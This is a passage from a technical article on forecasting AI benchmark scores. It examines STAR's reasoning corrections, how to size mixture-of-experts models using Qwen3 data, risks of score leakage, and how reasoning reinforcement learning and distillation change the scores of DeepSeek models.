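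The total subtracts points of error from percentages, so it has no natural unit and can be negative. The team's reported gain of 14.46% over plain PMF is a percentage of this total and does not mean that errors fell by 14.46%. In the MAE column, which is easier to interpret, the whole reasoning stage reduced the average error by about 0.8 points, and family evidence accounted for 0.2 of that.

Family evidence raised the total by 0.79, from 64.26 to 65.05. The full system's total had a standard deviation of 0.82 across five runs, so a gain this small could be partly due to chance. The gain of 3.05 from the whole reasoning stage is more convincing. The gain from family evidence may also depend on the order of the steps, since similar models often include family members, and any benefit from that overlap is counted under whichever evidence is added first.

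Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that family evidence added little to the evidence from models with similar results. Removing all other models by the same developer from their matrix did not significantly change accuracy at their threshold of p < 0.01, although the change in percentage error came close (p = 0.011). Removing the models with the most similar results clearly made forecasts worse. Half of each model's scores were visible here too, which left less for family evidence to add.

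STAR's reasoning stage helped less when more scores were known. With about 17 known scores per new model, it raised the total by only 1.00 and reduced the MAE from 4.3 to 4.0 points.

STAR's gains were far larger on new benchmarks. When the team hid every score on the maths benchmark MathVista, the statistical stage missed by 44.6 points and STAR by 11.3. On benchmarks that involve reading text in images, the errors were 38.4 and 19.4 points. But guessing the average score would normally miss by much less than 45 points, and in the earlier sparse test the global mean missed by only 13.0. Much of STAR's advantage on new benchmarks therefore comes from correcting large errors that a simpler fallback might also have prevented.

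The corrections are cheap. The team estimates one to two cents per forecast, or $3 to $5 for ten new models on 28 benchmarks.

### Placing a model by its relatives

Wang and colleagues describe two more successes and two failures. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the tiny errors in the first two rows are not typical of the system, whose average error is 5.7 points.

| Model and benchmark | Main reference | Forecast | Error |
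|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CCBench | Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.94 | 0.16 |
| AKI-4B on MMBench | MiniCPM-V-2, which has the same encoder | 68.53 | 0.27 |
| AKI-4B on CCBench | MiniCPM-V-2 and GLM-4v-9B | 41.28 | 15.58 |
| Emu3 on MMBench | Other models with 8 billion parameters | 73.67 | 9.87 |

STAR predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score less than a point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54.1 on CCBench, which has 510 questions about Chinese culture. Its reasoning was that the step from 3.5 to 3.7 suggested a minor improvement and that Anthropic's models had little advantage on Chinese culture. Copying 3.5 Sonnet's score would have missed by 1 point at most, so the reasoning added little accuracy here. A small step in version number is also an unreliable sign of a small improvement, as GLM's large gain from 5.2 to 5.3 showed.

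**AKI-4B** was Sony's first vision-language model, so there were no scores from other models in its family. STAR used MiniCPM-V-2 as a reference because both models have the SigLIP-400M vision encoder, and raised the statistical estimate of AKI-4B's MMBench score from 66.53 to 68.53. This reduced the error from about 2 points to 0.27.

One success doesn't show that the shared encoder made MiniCPM-V-2 a good reference. The AKI-4B paper, *Seeing is Understanding* (2025), allows a broader check because it compares the model with MiniCPM-V-2 and five other small open models. The last column below is the average score of those five.

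| Benchmark | AKI-4B | MiniCPM-V-2 | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED (image understanding) | 69.4 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| LLaVA-W (open-ended answers about images) | 74.6 | 69.2 | 60.2 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 38.7 | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 32.1 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 88.1 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 40.8 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
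| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.9 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| *Mean absolute error as a forecast* | | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Copying MiniCPM-V-2's scores would have been slightly more accurate than averaging the other models' scores, but only because of LLaVA-W. On the remaining six benchmarks, the average would have had the smaller error, 2.7 points compared with 3.3. Several of the five models also use versions of SigLIP, so the encoder may still matter. But knowing that MiniCPM-V-2 had the same encoder added little to knowing how small open models usually perform.

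On CCBench, the same reference was badly misleading because the developers of MiniCPM-V-2 and GLM-4v-9B had trained them for Chinese. STAR lowered its forecast by 6 points because Sony had no record in Chinese-language AI, but AKI-4B scored only 25.7, so the correction should have been more than three times as large.

The comparison failed because the two models shared the SigLIP encoder but not the language backbone or the training data. SigLIP gives both models similar visual information about a picture of a festival or a dish, but knowing the festival's name and what it commemorates depends mostly on the backbone and the training data. In the encoder-swap experiments, too, a shared backbone was usually a better predictor of scores on knowledge tests than a shared encoder. A better reference for AKI-4B on CCBench would have been a model with the same backbone and little Chinese training.

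STAR predicted that Emu3 would perform like other models with 8 billion parameters, which scored 72 to 73 on MMBench, but Emu3 scored 63.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that Emu3 may have a different architecture or training method.

In *Emu3*, Xinlong Wang, Xiaosong Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a single network that they trained from scratch on text, images and video. A separate tokenizer turns each 512-by-512-pixel image into 4,096 discrete tokens, and the network learns to predict the next text or image token. They report that Emu3 has no CLIP encoder and did not start from an existing language model. Most models of its size inherit both visual and language skills from networks that others have already trained, so models with the same parameter count can begin training with different skills.

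These facts were a reason to expect a lower score, but they didn't indicate how much lower. *Emu3* lists another model without a separate pretrained encoder, EVE-7B, at 52.3 on MMBench. A forecast based on that score would have been 11.5 points too low instead of too high. Wang and colleagues point out that Emu3's predecessor, Emu2, scored 63.6, almost exactly the same as Emu3. That match may be a coincidence, because Emu2 has 37 billion parameters and processes images differently.

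### Could the forecaster have known the scores already?

A language model's forecast is not evidence that it can predict scores if it had already seen the result in its training data or in the documents it retrieved.

GPT-5.1's training data is probably not a serious problem for STAR's main test. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, and the test models came out from January 2025 onwards. Developers can add newer material late in training, but if GPT-5.1 had memorised the scores, it should have done well without any documents. Instead, its corrections without documents lowered the total score from 64.05 to 62.52. The team also ran STAR with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, before the test models came out. Its total was 66.90, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 67.10.

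Emu3 is an exception to the date rule. Its paper reported an MMBench score of 58.5 in September 2024, so GPT-5.1 could have seen that score in training. The main test leaves the scores of models this old visible, so the Emu3 forecast presumably comes from one of the team's other experiments. GPT-5.1 forecast almost 74, which suggests that it did not recall the published score.

Retrieved documents are a bigger risk. STAR collects material from around a model's release, when the main source is often the developer's own paper, which nearly always includes results. *Seeing is Understanding* reports that AKI-4B scored 73.1 on MMBench's development set. STAR was predicting the score on a different set of MMBench questions, but the published figure would still have been a strong clue. The team's filter is supposed to remove such numbers, and nothing about the forecast of 68.53 suggests that it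 missed this one. The team plans to publish its retrieval logs, which would let others check the filter.

A forecaster that can search the web can identify the paper containing the answer even when the benchmark's name is hidden. Park and colleagues first gave GPT-5 its built-in web search, but found that this made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable. They then switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

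They also ran a test that makes leakage much less likely. Between 5 and 23 September 2025, they collected 79 results from newly released papers and made their forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers. They discarded any forecast for which the search had found the source paper. GPT-5 missed by 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for the average of the scores. GPT-5's errors were close to those on the older papers, so its earlier accuracy did not depend mainly on remembering published results. The tested models were already familiar, but the same procedure would work for a new model if forecasters recorded their predictions before anyone published its scores.

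## When a family moves to a mixture-of-experts design

Scaling curves and constrained PMF both take a model's size as an input. This works while every model in a family is dense. But a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two sizes, and a forecaster has to decide which one to compare with the older models' single size.

### How routing works

Each layer of a dense language model contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE model replaces this network, in most or all layers, with a set of networks called *experts* and a small *router* that chooses between them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure. For each token:

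1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts those scores into weights that add up to 1. Expert i gets the weight e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using these weights.

Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and runs the top two (k = 2). The first and third experts run, with weights of e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27. The other two don't run for this token but may run for the next. Developers also add a training penalty for uneven use, because a router can otherwise learn to send almost all tokens to a few experts.

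The idle experts still take up memory. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts with 0.5 billion parameters each, counted across all layers. If each token uses four experts, the model has 33 billion total parameters (1 + 64 × 0.5) and 3 billion active ones (1 + 4 × 0.5). Its developer might call it "33B-A3B".

Total parameters limit how much the model can store. Active parameters determine how much computation each token needs, so the estimate of training compute becomes C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens. Counting rules differ slightly. For example, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) excludes the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, from its active parameter count.

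### Three forecasts for the same model

Alibaba's Qwen3 family provides real scores for testing which measure of size to use. Qwen (2025) lists six dense models and two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Both MoE models have 128 experts and use eight per token. The team trained the whole family on the same 36 trillion tokens and tested the base versions in the same way, so differences in data and post-training don't affect the comparison.

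The table gives the dense models' scores on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, and on two reasoning tests, BBH (hard puzzles and logic tasks) and MATH (competition problems).

| Dense model | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.8 | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| 1.7B | 62.6 | 54.5 | 43.5 |
| 4B | 73.0 | 72.6 | 54.1 |
| 8B | 76.9 | 78.4 | 60.8 |
| 14B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| 32B | 83.6 | 87.4 | 61.6 |

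An S-shaped curve of the kind used for scaling laws fits these scores reasonably well:

accuracy ≈ σ(a + b × log₁₀ N),

where N is the size in billions. For MMLU, a least-squares fit gives a = 0.351 and b = 0.912. If the forecaster puts in the smaller MoE model's total of 30, the forecast is σ(0.351 + 0.912 × 1.477) = σ(1.70), or 84.5%. Putting in its 3 active parameters gives 68.7%.

One compromise is the *geometric mean*, the square root of total times active. For the smaller model this is √(30 × 3) ≈ 9.5 billion, and for the larger one it is about 72 billion. These are the forecasts from all three sizes:

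| MoE model and benchmark | From total | From active | From geometric mean | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B-A3B, MMLU | 84.5 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| 30B-A3B, BBH | 87.7 | 65.1 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| 30B-A3B, MATH | 66.4 | 48.3 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| 235B-A22B, MMLU | 92.5 | 82.9 | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| 235B-A22B, BBH | 95.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| 235B-A22B, MATH | 79.5 | 64.1 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| *Mean absolute error* | 6.0 | 9.3 | 2.2 | |

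Forecasts were too high in all six cases when based on total parameters and too low in all six when based on active parameters. Forecasts based on the geometric mean of the two were much closer. But these are only two models from one family, and some of the error comes from the curve fitted to the dense models. On MATH, the dense models stopped improving at 14 billion parameters, so the curve is 5 points too high even for the dense 32B model. The larger MoE model is also far bigger than the largest dense one, and any curve is less reliable that far beyond its data.

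### What dense size is an MoE model worth?

The smaller MoE model can be compared with its dense siblings by interpolating between their scores, without fitting a curve. It performs like a dense model of about 16 billion parameters on MMLU and 15 billion on BBH, but only 7 billion on MATH, where it scored below the dense 8B model. Qwen says the family's MoE models match dense ones while using only a fifth as many active parameters. That describes the MMLU and BBH results well but overstates the MATH result.

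The three choices of size are special cases of one formula:

equivalent dense size = total^w × active^(1−w).

A w of 1 gives the total parameter count, 0 gives the active count, and 0.5 gives their geometric mean. The next table shows the w that each of four comparisons implies. The first two come from *Towards Greater Leverage*, in which Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model for comparison.

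| MoE model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Dense model with similar results | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16B | 2.8B | 6.7B | 7B | 0.53 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5B | 0.85B | 3.9B | 6.1B | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, on MMLU | 30B | 3B | 9.5B | about 16B | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, on MATH | 30B | 3B | 9.5B | about 7B | 0.35 |

The geometric mean is a sensible starting point, but no single w fits every model or every benchmark.

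Tian and colleagues went further and trained more than 300 models to predict the equivalent size from the design. They define *efficiency leverage* (EL) as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. If both see the same data, EL is also roughly the ratio of the equivalent dense size to the active size. Their formula is

EL = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), where α = a + d log C.

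C is the training compute. Â is the share of experts that run on each token plus 0.016, a constant that limits the benefit of using very few experts. G is the *granularity*, which is higher when the experts are smaller and more numerous. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The formula reproduces the team's predictions when the logarithm of C is base 10 and that of G is base 2.

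Ling-mini-beta activates 3.4% of its experts and has a granularity of 12. At 10²² FLOPs, the exponent is −0.444 − 0.419 + 0.215 ≈ −0.65, so EL is 0.050^(−0.65) ≈ 7. Multiplying this by the model's 0.85 billion active parameters gives an equivalent dense size of about 6 billion. This agrees with the team's finding that the model matched their 6.1-billion-parameter dense model.

The formula is less accurate for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For any granularity between 4 and 12, it gives an equivalent size of 20 to 22 billion parameters, well above the 15 or 16 billion implied by the model's MMLU and BBH scores. But this is a long extrapolation, since Alibaba used about 2,000 times the largest compute budget in the team's main experiments.

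The amount of training data also affects what an MoE model is worth. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula for loss to more than 280 dense and MoE models:

loss = a Ê^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c.

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and Ê an adjusted count of the experts. The other symbols are fitted constants. Because Ê appears in both exponents, the benefit of adding experts depends on model size and the number of training tokens.

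They draw a rule of thumb from this for models with up to eight experts. An MoE model with k experts will beat a dense model of the same total size, trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, if the MoE model is trained on k times as many tokens. For example, a four-expert model with 1.1 billion total parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, beats a dense model of that size trained on 8 billion. An MoE model can therefore perform as well as a dense model larger than its own total size if the dense model had much less training. In Qwen3, where all the models were trained on the same data, the MoE models performed like dense models smaller than their own total size.

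Finer details of the design matter less than total size, active size and the amount of training data, which give a forecaster most of the useful information about the design. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) held both sizes fixed and varied granularity, which changed the loss by about 1% at most. That is smaller than the error of about 4% that Choshen and colleagues consider the best a forecaster can usually expect. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) likewise builds its scaling law mainly on the two sizes and the amount of data.

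Even a perfect estimate of equivalent size would leave errors on individual benchmarks, because these laws all predict loss rather than benchmark scores. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart ended with almost the same loss and with average scores of 45.5 and 44.0. But using the dense model's scores as predictions would have given an average error of 3.0 points across the 34 benchmarks. The MoE model scored 12 points lower on BBH and 16 points higher on HumanEval-Plus, a coding test.

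### Does sparsity help recall more than reasoning?

Forecasts would improve if these differences followed a pattern. The leading candidate is that extra experts help a model remember facts more than they help it reason. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Mixture of Parrots*. In their experiments, memorisation kept improving as they added experts without changing the active size, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that some graph problems cannot be solved with any number of experts of a certain width, although a slightly wider dense model solves them easily.

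For predicting recall of facts, later evidence strongly favours total parameters over active parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,311 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Among 41 MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. Scores rose by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters, in both dense and MoE models. Fitting a separate curve to the MoE models did not improve estimates of their sizes from their scores, so on this kind of test a forecaster can use an MoE model's total parameter count with a curve fitted to dense models.

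One exception is Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion total parameters but scored like an 18-billion-parameter model, close to its 17 billion active parameters. Li suggests that it scored low because its developer had trained it to decline many questions, and declined questions count as wrong here.

Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts can lower reasoning scores. They trained families of MoE models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active. As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, kept rising, but scores on GSM8K, the school maths test, rose and then fell, even though the training loss was still improving. Scores on two coding tests declined similarly once the active size was large enough.

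The team's explanation is that reasoning benefits from more computation on each token, which depends on the active size, but also needs enough training data for each parameter. Dividing a fixed amount of data between more experts leaves each with less. In these experiments, GSM8K scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters. Neither reinforcement learning on maths problems nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the decline above that size.

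The data shortage should not affect most recent large models. Qwen3-235B-A22B was trained on about 150 tokens per total parameter and Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 1,200. Nakamura and colleagues say that with more data the best design might be sparser, even for reasoning. Active size could still have an effect, which would explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse on MATH than on MMLU, but not why it did as well on BBH as on MMLU, or why Ling-mini-beta's lead over its dense counterpart was larger on maths (1.8 points) than on professional knowledge (0.7).

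Comparisons of finished models are just as mixed:

- *MobileMoE* (2026) compared small MoE models with dense ones and found the largest advantage on knowledge and reading tests.
- In *SWE-QA* (2026), two MoE families did worse than dense models on questions that require linking several parts of a codebase. The paper warns that the sample is small and that training data could explain the gap.
- *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that MoE models gave the best accuracy for the computation they used on hard science and maths tests. A model can do that and still be weak for its total size.
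- In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the dense 27B and the MoE 35B-A3B versions of Qwen 3.5 each solved 1 of the 12 runs hard enough to separate models. The two Qwen 3.6 versions each solved 4.

The last result would make a 35B-A3B model equivalent to a dense model of about 27 billion parameters on agent tasks, far above the 10 billion given by the geometric mean of its total and active parameters. But 4 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%, so this test could miss a large difference between the two designs.

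The evidence supports using total parameters to predict scores on tests of obscure facts. For reasoning tests, the geometric mean of total and active parameters is a reasonable default, with a wide margin of error. There isn't strong support for lowering the forecast further just because the model is an MoE.

### Removing every MoE model from the score matrix

All of these comparisons assume that the forecaster knows both sizes and has dense siblings to compare with. Wang and colleagues used STAR to test a harder case on vision-language models. They hid all 167 scores of the ten MoE models in their matrix, then predicted them after training on the 3,535 scores of the other 275 models.

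| Method | RMSE | MAE | Rank correlation | Within three places of true rank | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PMF | 11.01 | 8.61 | 0.80 | 77.7% | 73.28 |
| PMF with description features | 11.73 | 9.55 | 0.76 | 72.9% | 69.18 |
| Full STAR, with the reasoning stage | 10.68 | 7.69 | 0.79 | 80.7% | 74.69 |

Plain PMF predicts the benchmark average for any model without scores, so the first row shows how accurate a forecast can be without using any information about the new models. Adding features from the models' descriptions made the forecasts worse. The language model's corrections more than offset this, but full STAR's average error was still only 0.9 points lower than plain PMF's.

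Plain PMF can't distinguish between the ten models, so its correlation of 0.80 must come from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The "within three places" measure appears to rank the models on each benchmark. With 167 scores on 28 benchmarks, a typical benchmark has scores for about six of the ten models, and a random order of six puts 83% of them within three places. If the scores are concentrated on fewer benchmarks, that figure could be as low as 58%. None of the three methods clearly did better than a random order.

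Adding the features lowered the total score by 4.1 points, but 1.6 of those came from the "within three places" measure. The 0.9-point rise in average error is a better guide to the size of the harm.

### Misleading features or too few models?

Wang and colleagues argue that the program learned to interpret model descriptions from dense models, which leads to errors on MoE models. This is plausible because, in a matrix of dense models, a description that mentions 30 billion parameters usually belongs to a strong model. The program would then predict high scores for a 30B-A3B model too, and the Qwen3 results suggest that such a forecast would be too high. The published results give only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether the forecasts were too high.

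The result may also be due to chance, because it comes from only ten models. Their 167 scores are not independent, since a model that is weaker than expected on one benchmark is usually weaker than expected on others. If the features' effect on a model's average error had a standard deviation of 3 points across models, the standard error over ten models would be 3/√10 ≈ 0.9 points, as large as the harm itself. The team reports a spread of about 0.6 points in the total score over five runs, but all five runs used the same ten models, so this spread leaves out the variation that would come from having different MoE models in the matrix.

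Some evidence supports the team's explanation. In the same kind of test, the features improved forecasts for RLHF-trained models and for the top-ranked models, so they do not harm forecasts for every unfamiliar group. A stronger check would repeatedly remove ten random dense models and count how often the features worsen forecasts as much as they did here. Without that check, the MoE result is a reason for caution but only weak evidence of a general failure.

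The improvement from the reasoning stage rests on the same small sample and may also reflect leaked scores. STAR's main test selected models by release date, but this one selected them by architecture, so the language model may have had access to published scores for some of them.

### Should the problem persist?

A forecaster today can use data from MoE models as well as dense ones. Of the 93 open models of known size that Li used to fit the curve for factual recall, 41 are MoE models. With examples like these in the matrix, a program can learn how MoE models differ from dense ones, and the failure in Wang and colleagues' test should mostly disappear for MoE models similar to those examples. Wang and colleagues did not report a test that kept some MoE models in the matrix, which would show how many are needed to correct the failure.

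The program also needs suitable features. Zhao and colleagues' constrained PMF has a single column for the size of the language backbone, so someone has to choose whether to enter an MoE model's total or active parameters. Separate columns for the logarithms of the two counts would avoid this choice. The program could then learn the equivalent of w for each benchmark, giving more weight to total size on tests of facts if the data support it.

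Even then, prediction will stay difficult for models much sparser than any in the matrix and for closed models, whose sizes are usually secret. The two Qwen3 models use about 10% of their parameters on each token, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, judging by its name, uses about 4%. The wider the gap between total and active parameter counts, the more an error in w affects the prediction.

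A developer's first MoE model is hard to predict for a different reason, since there are no MoE siblings to compare it with. Developers sometimes build an MoE model from a dense model's weights, which researchers call *upcycling*. The dense model's scores are then a natural starting point for the prediction.

Having one MoE sibling may not solve the problem either. If a forecaster had used Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores to estimate w for each of the three benchmarks and applied those values to Qwen3-235B-A22B, the forecasts would have been 3.1 points too high on average. The plain geometric mean, which uses no MoE scores, was off by only 1.6 points.

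## When the training method changes or the model outruns its predecessors

A new training method can make a model score differently from its relatives even when the design stays the same. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, produced a large gap of this kind.

### New training on the same base

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 a month later. V3 is R1's predecessor but not its parent, because both models start from the same weights, called DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company used reinforcement learning to turn that base into a reasoning model. For each training question:

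1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing its final number with the correct one, and gives it a reward r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, calculated over the 16 rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A rule called *clipping* limits how far each update can go.

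Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The real reward also includes a term for correct formatting.

DeepSeek first applied this method directly to the base model, which produced R1-Zero. For R1, it added rounds of fine-tuning on examples and more reinforcement learning.

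| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP (reading) | 89.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
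| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | – | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

A forecaster who copied V3's scores would have done well on the first few rows and very badly on the last two. Across the 20 benchmarks on which DeepSeek scores both models out of 100, the mean absolute error is 12.1 points and the RMSE is 17.5. Four maths and programming contests account for almost 60% of the total error, with errors of 30 to 41 points each. On the other 16 benchmarks, the mean absolute error is 6.1 points, about the same as for an ordinary new version on SWE-bench Verified.

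The large misses were on the kinds of task that the new training rewarded, which have answers a program can check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test takes a long time to run, and R1 gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. The last stage of R1's training added rewards based on human preferences. It raised the score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score rose by less than 2 points. A forecaster who knows what the new training rewards can tell which old scores to distrust, but still has to guess how much they will change.

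The test conditions also differed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while R1's limit was 32,768. V3's AIME score is the same in the V3 report and the R1 paper, so DeepSeek probably did not rerun V3 with the higher limit. Extra output alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the models. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. V3's LiveCodeBench score fell from 40.5 to 36.2 in the R1 paper because that paper used questions from a longer period.

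The break also looks smaller than it was because DeepSeek generated part of V3's fine-tuning data with an internal version of R1, so V3 had already learned some of R1's behavior. During R1-Zero's training, the base model's AIME score rose 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Borrowing scores from an unrelated reasoning model

R1's scores were much closer to those of OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model from another company, than to V3's. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all three models on ten benchmarks. Using V3's scores as predictions for R1 gives an average error of 14.6 points, compared with 3.7 for o1's scores. On AIME, o1 scored 79.2 and R1 scored 79.8.

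Predicting R1's scores from o1's was least accurate on SimpleQA, where o1 scored 47.0 and R1 scored 30.1. V3's score was only 5 points from R1's, presumably because knowledge of obscure facts comes mainly from the base model. A sensible forecast would have used o1's scores for the reasoning benchmarks and V3's for the factual ones.

Before R1's release, nobody outside DeepSeek could have known that it would match o1 rather than the smaller o1-mini, whose scores differed from R1's by 11.5 points on average. Using another company's scores as the prediction also assumes that the new model's base will respond to reasoning training as well as that company's did.

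### Why the same training helps one family and not another

Some base models hardly improve with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first tried a dense model with 7 billion parameters and an MoE model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32 billion parameters or more did. Size is only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

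In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that were random or favoured wrong answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose by 15 to 20 points or more. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards added 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse.

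Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which can strengthen habits that a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code that it doesn't run, and it tends to score higher when it writes this way. Training made this habit more common even though the rewards carried no information.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the base model's starting score was probably too low, because the test put each question in a chat format that the base model handles badly. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning the format.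 The instruction-tuned version gained very little, so even closely related models can respond differently.

Contamination can't explain all the differences in how models respond to reinforcement learning. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A forecaster who knew only the starting scores would have predicted the same result for both.

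The team also trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selection with more task-focused data. When both learned from the later checkpoint's answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models themselves. The gains also varied a lot by chance. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, but one run reached 80%.

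A parent's score is therefore a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. If other developers have already trained the same parent in a similar way, their gains are better evidence. Those gains should be measured on benchmarks newer than the parent, because the improvement from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

### Distillation: weights from one model, behaviour from another

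*DeepSeek-R1* also describes six smaller models distilled from R1. DeepSeek made them without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples it had generated with R1. A distilled model therefore has two ancestors, the parent it gets its weights from and the *teacher* it learns its behaviour from.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has Qwen2.5-32B as its parent and R1 as its teacher. The table compares four models whose scores a forecaster might have copied. DeepSeek does not report the parent's scores on these tests, so the first row uses a larger, instruction-tuned model from the same family. DeepSeek tested that model with the shorter output limit.

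| Scores copied from | Relation to the distilled model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Larger relative of the parent | 23.3 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Same parent, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 7.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Same teacher, different parent | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1.6 |
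| *Actual result* | | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | |

The scores of the teacher, R1, predicted the model's scores much better than those of the parent's family did, and they were closer on all four tests. Even the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which started from the same weights as the model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, were off by almost twice as much as R1's.

The advantage of predicting from the teacher's scores depends on the size of the student, the model that learns from it. Using R1's scores as the predictions gives an average error of 7 points for the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about 20 for those with 7 and 8 billion, and 38 for the smallest, with 1.5 billion. All six students learned from the same examples, but the small ones could not reproduce R1's results.

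The best predictor of a student model's scores was another student of the same teacher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student's scores predicted those of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student to within 1.6 points. The small Qwen and Llama students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, differed by only 2.7 points on average. The two families responded very differently to random rewards, but a teacher's worked examples seem to matter more than the student's family. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six students of one teacher.

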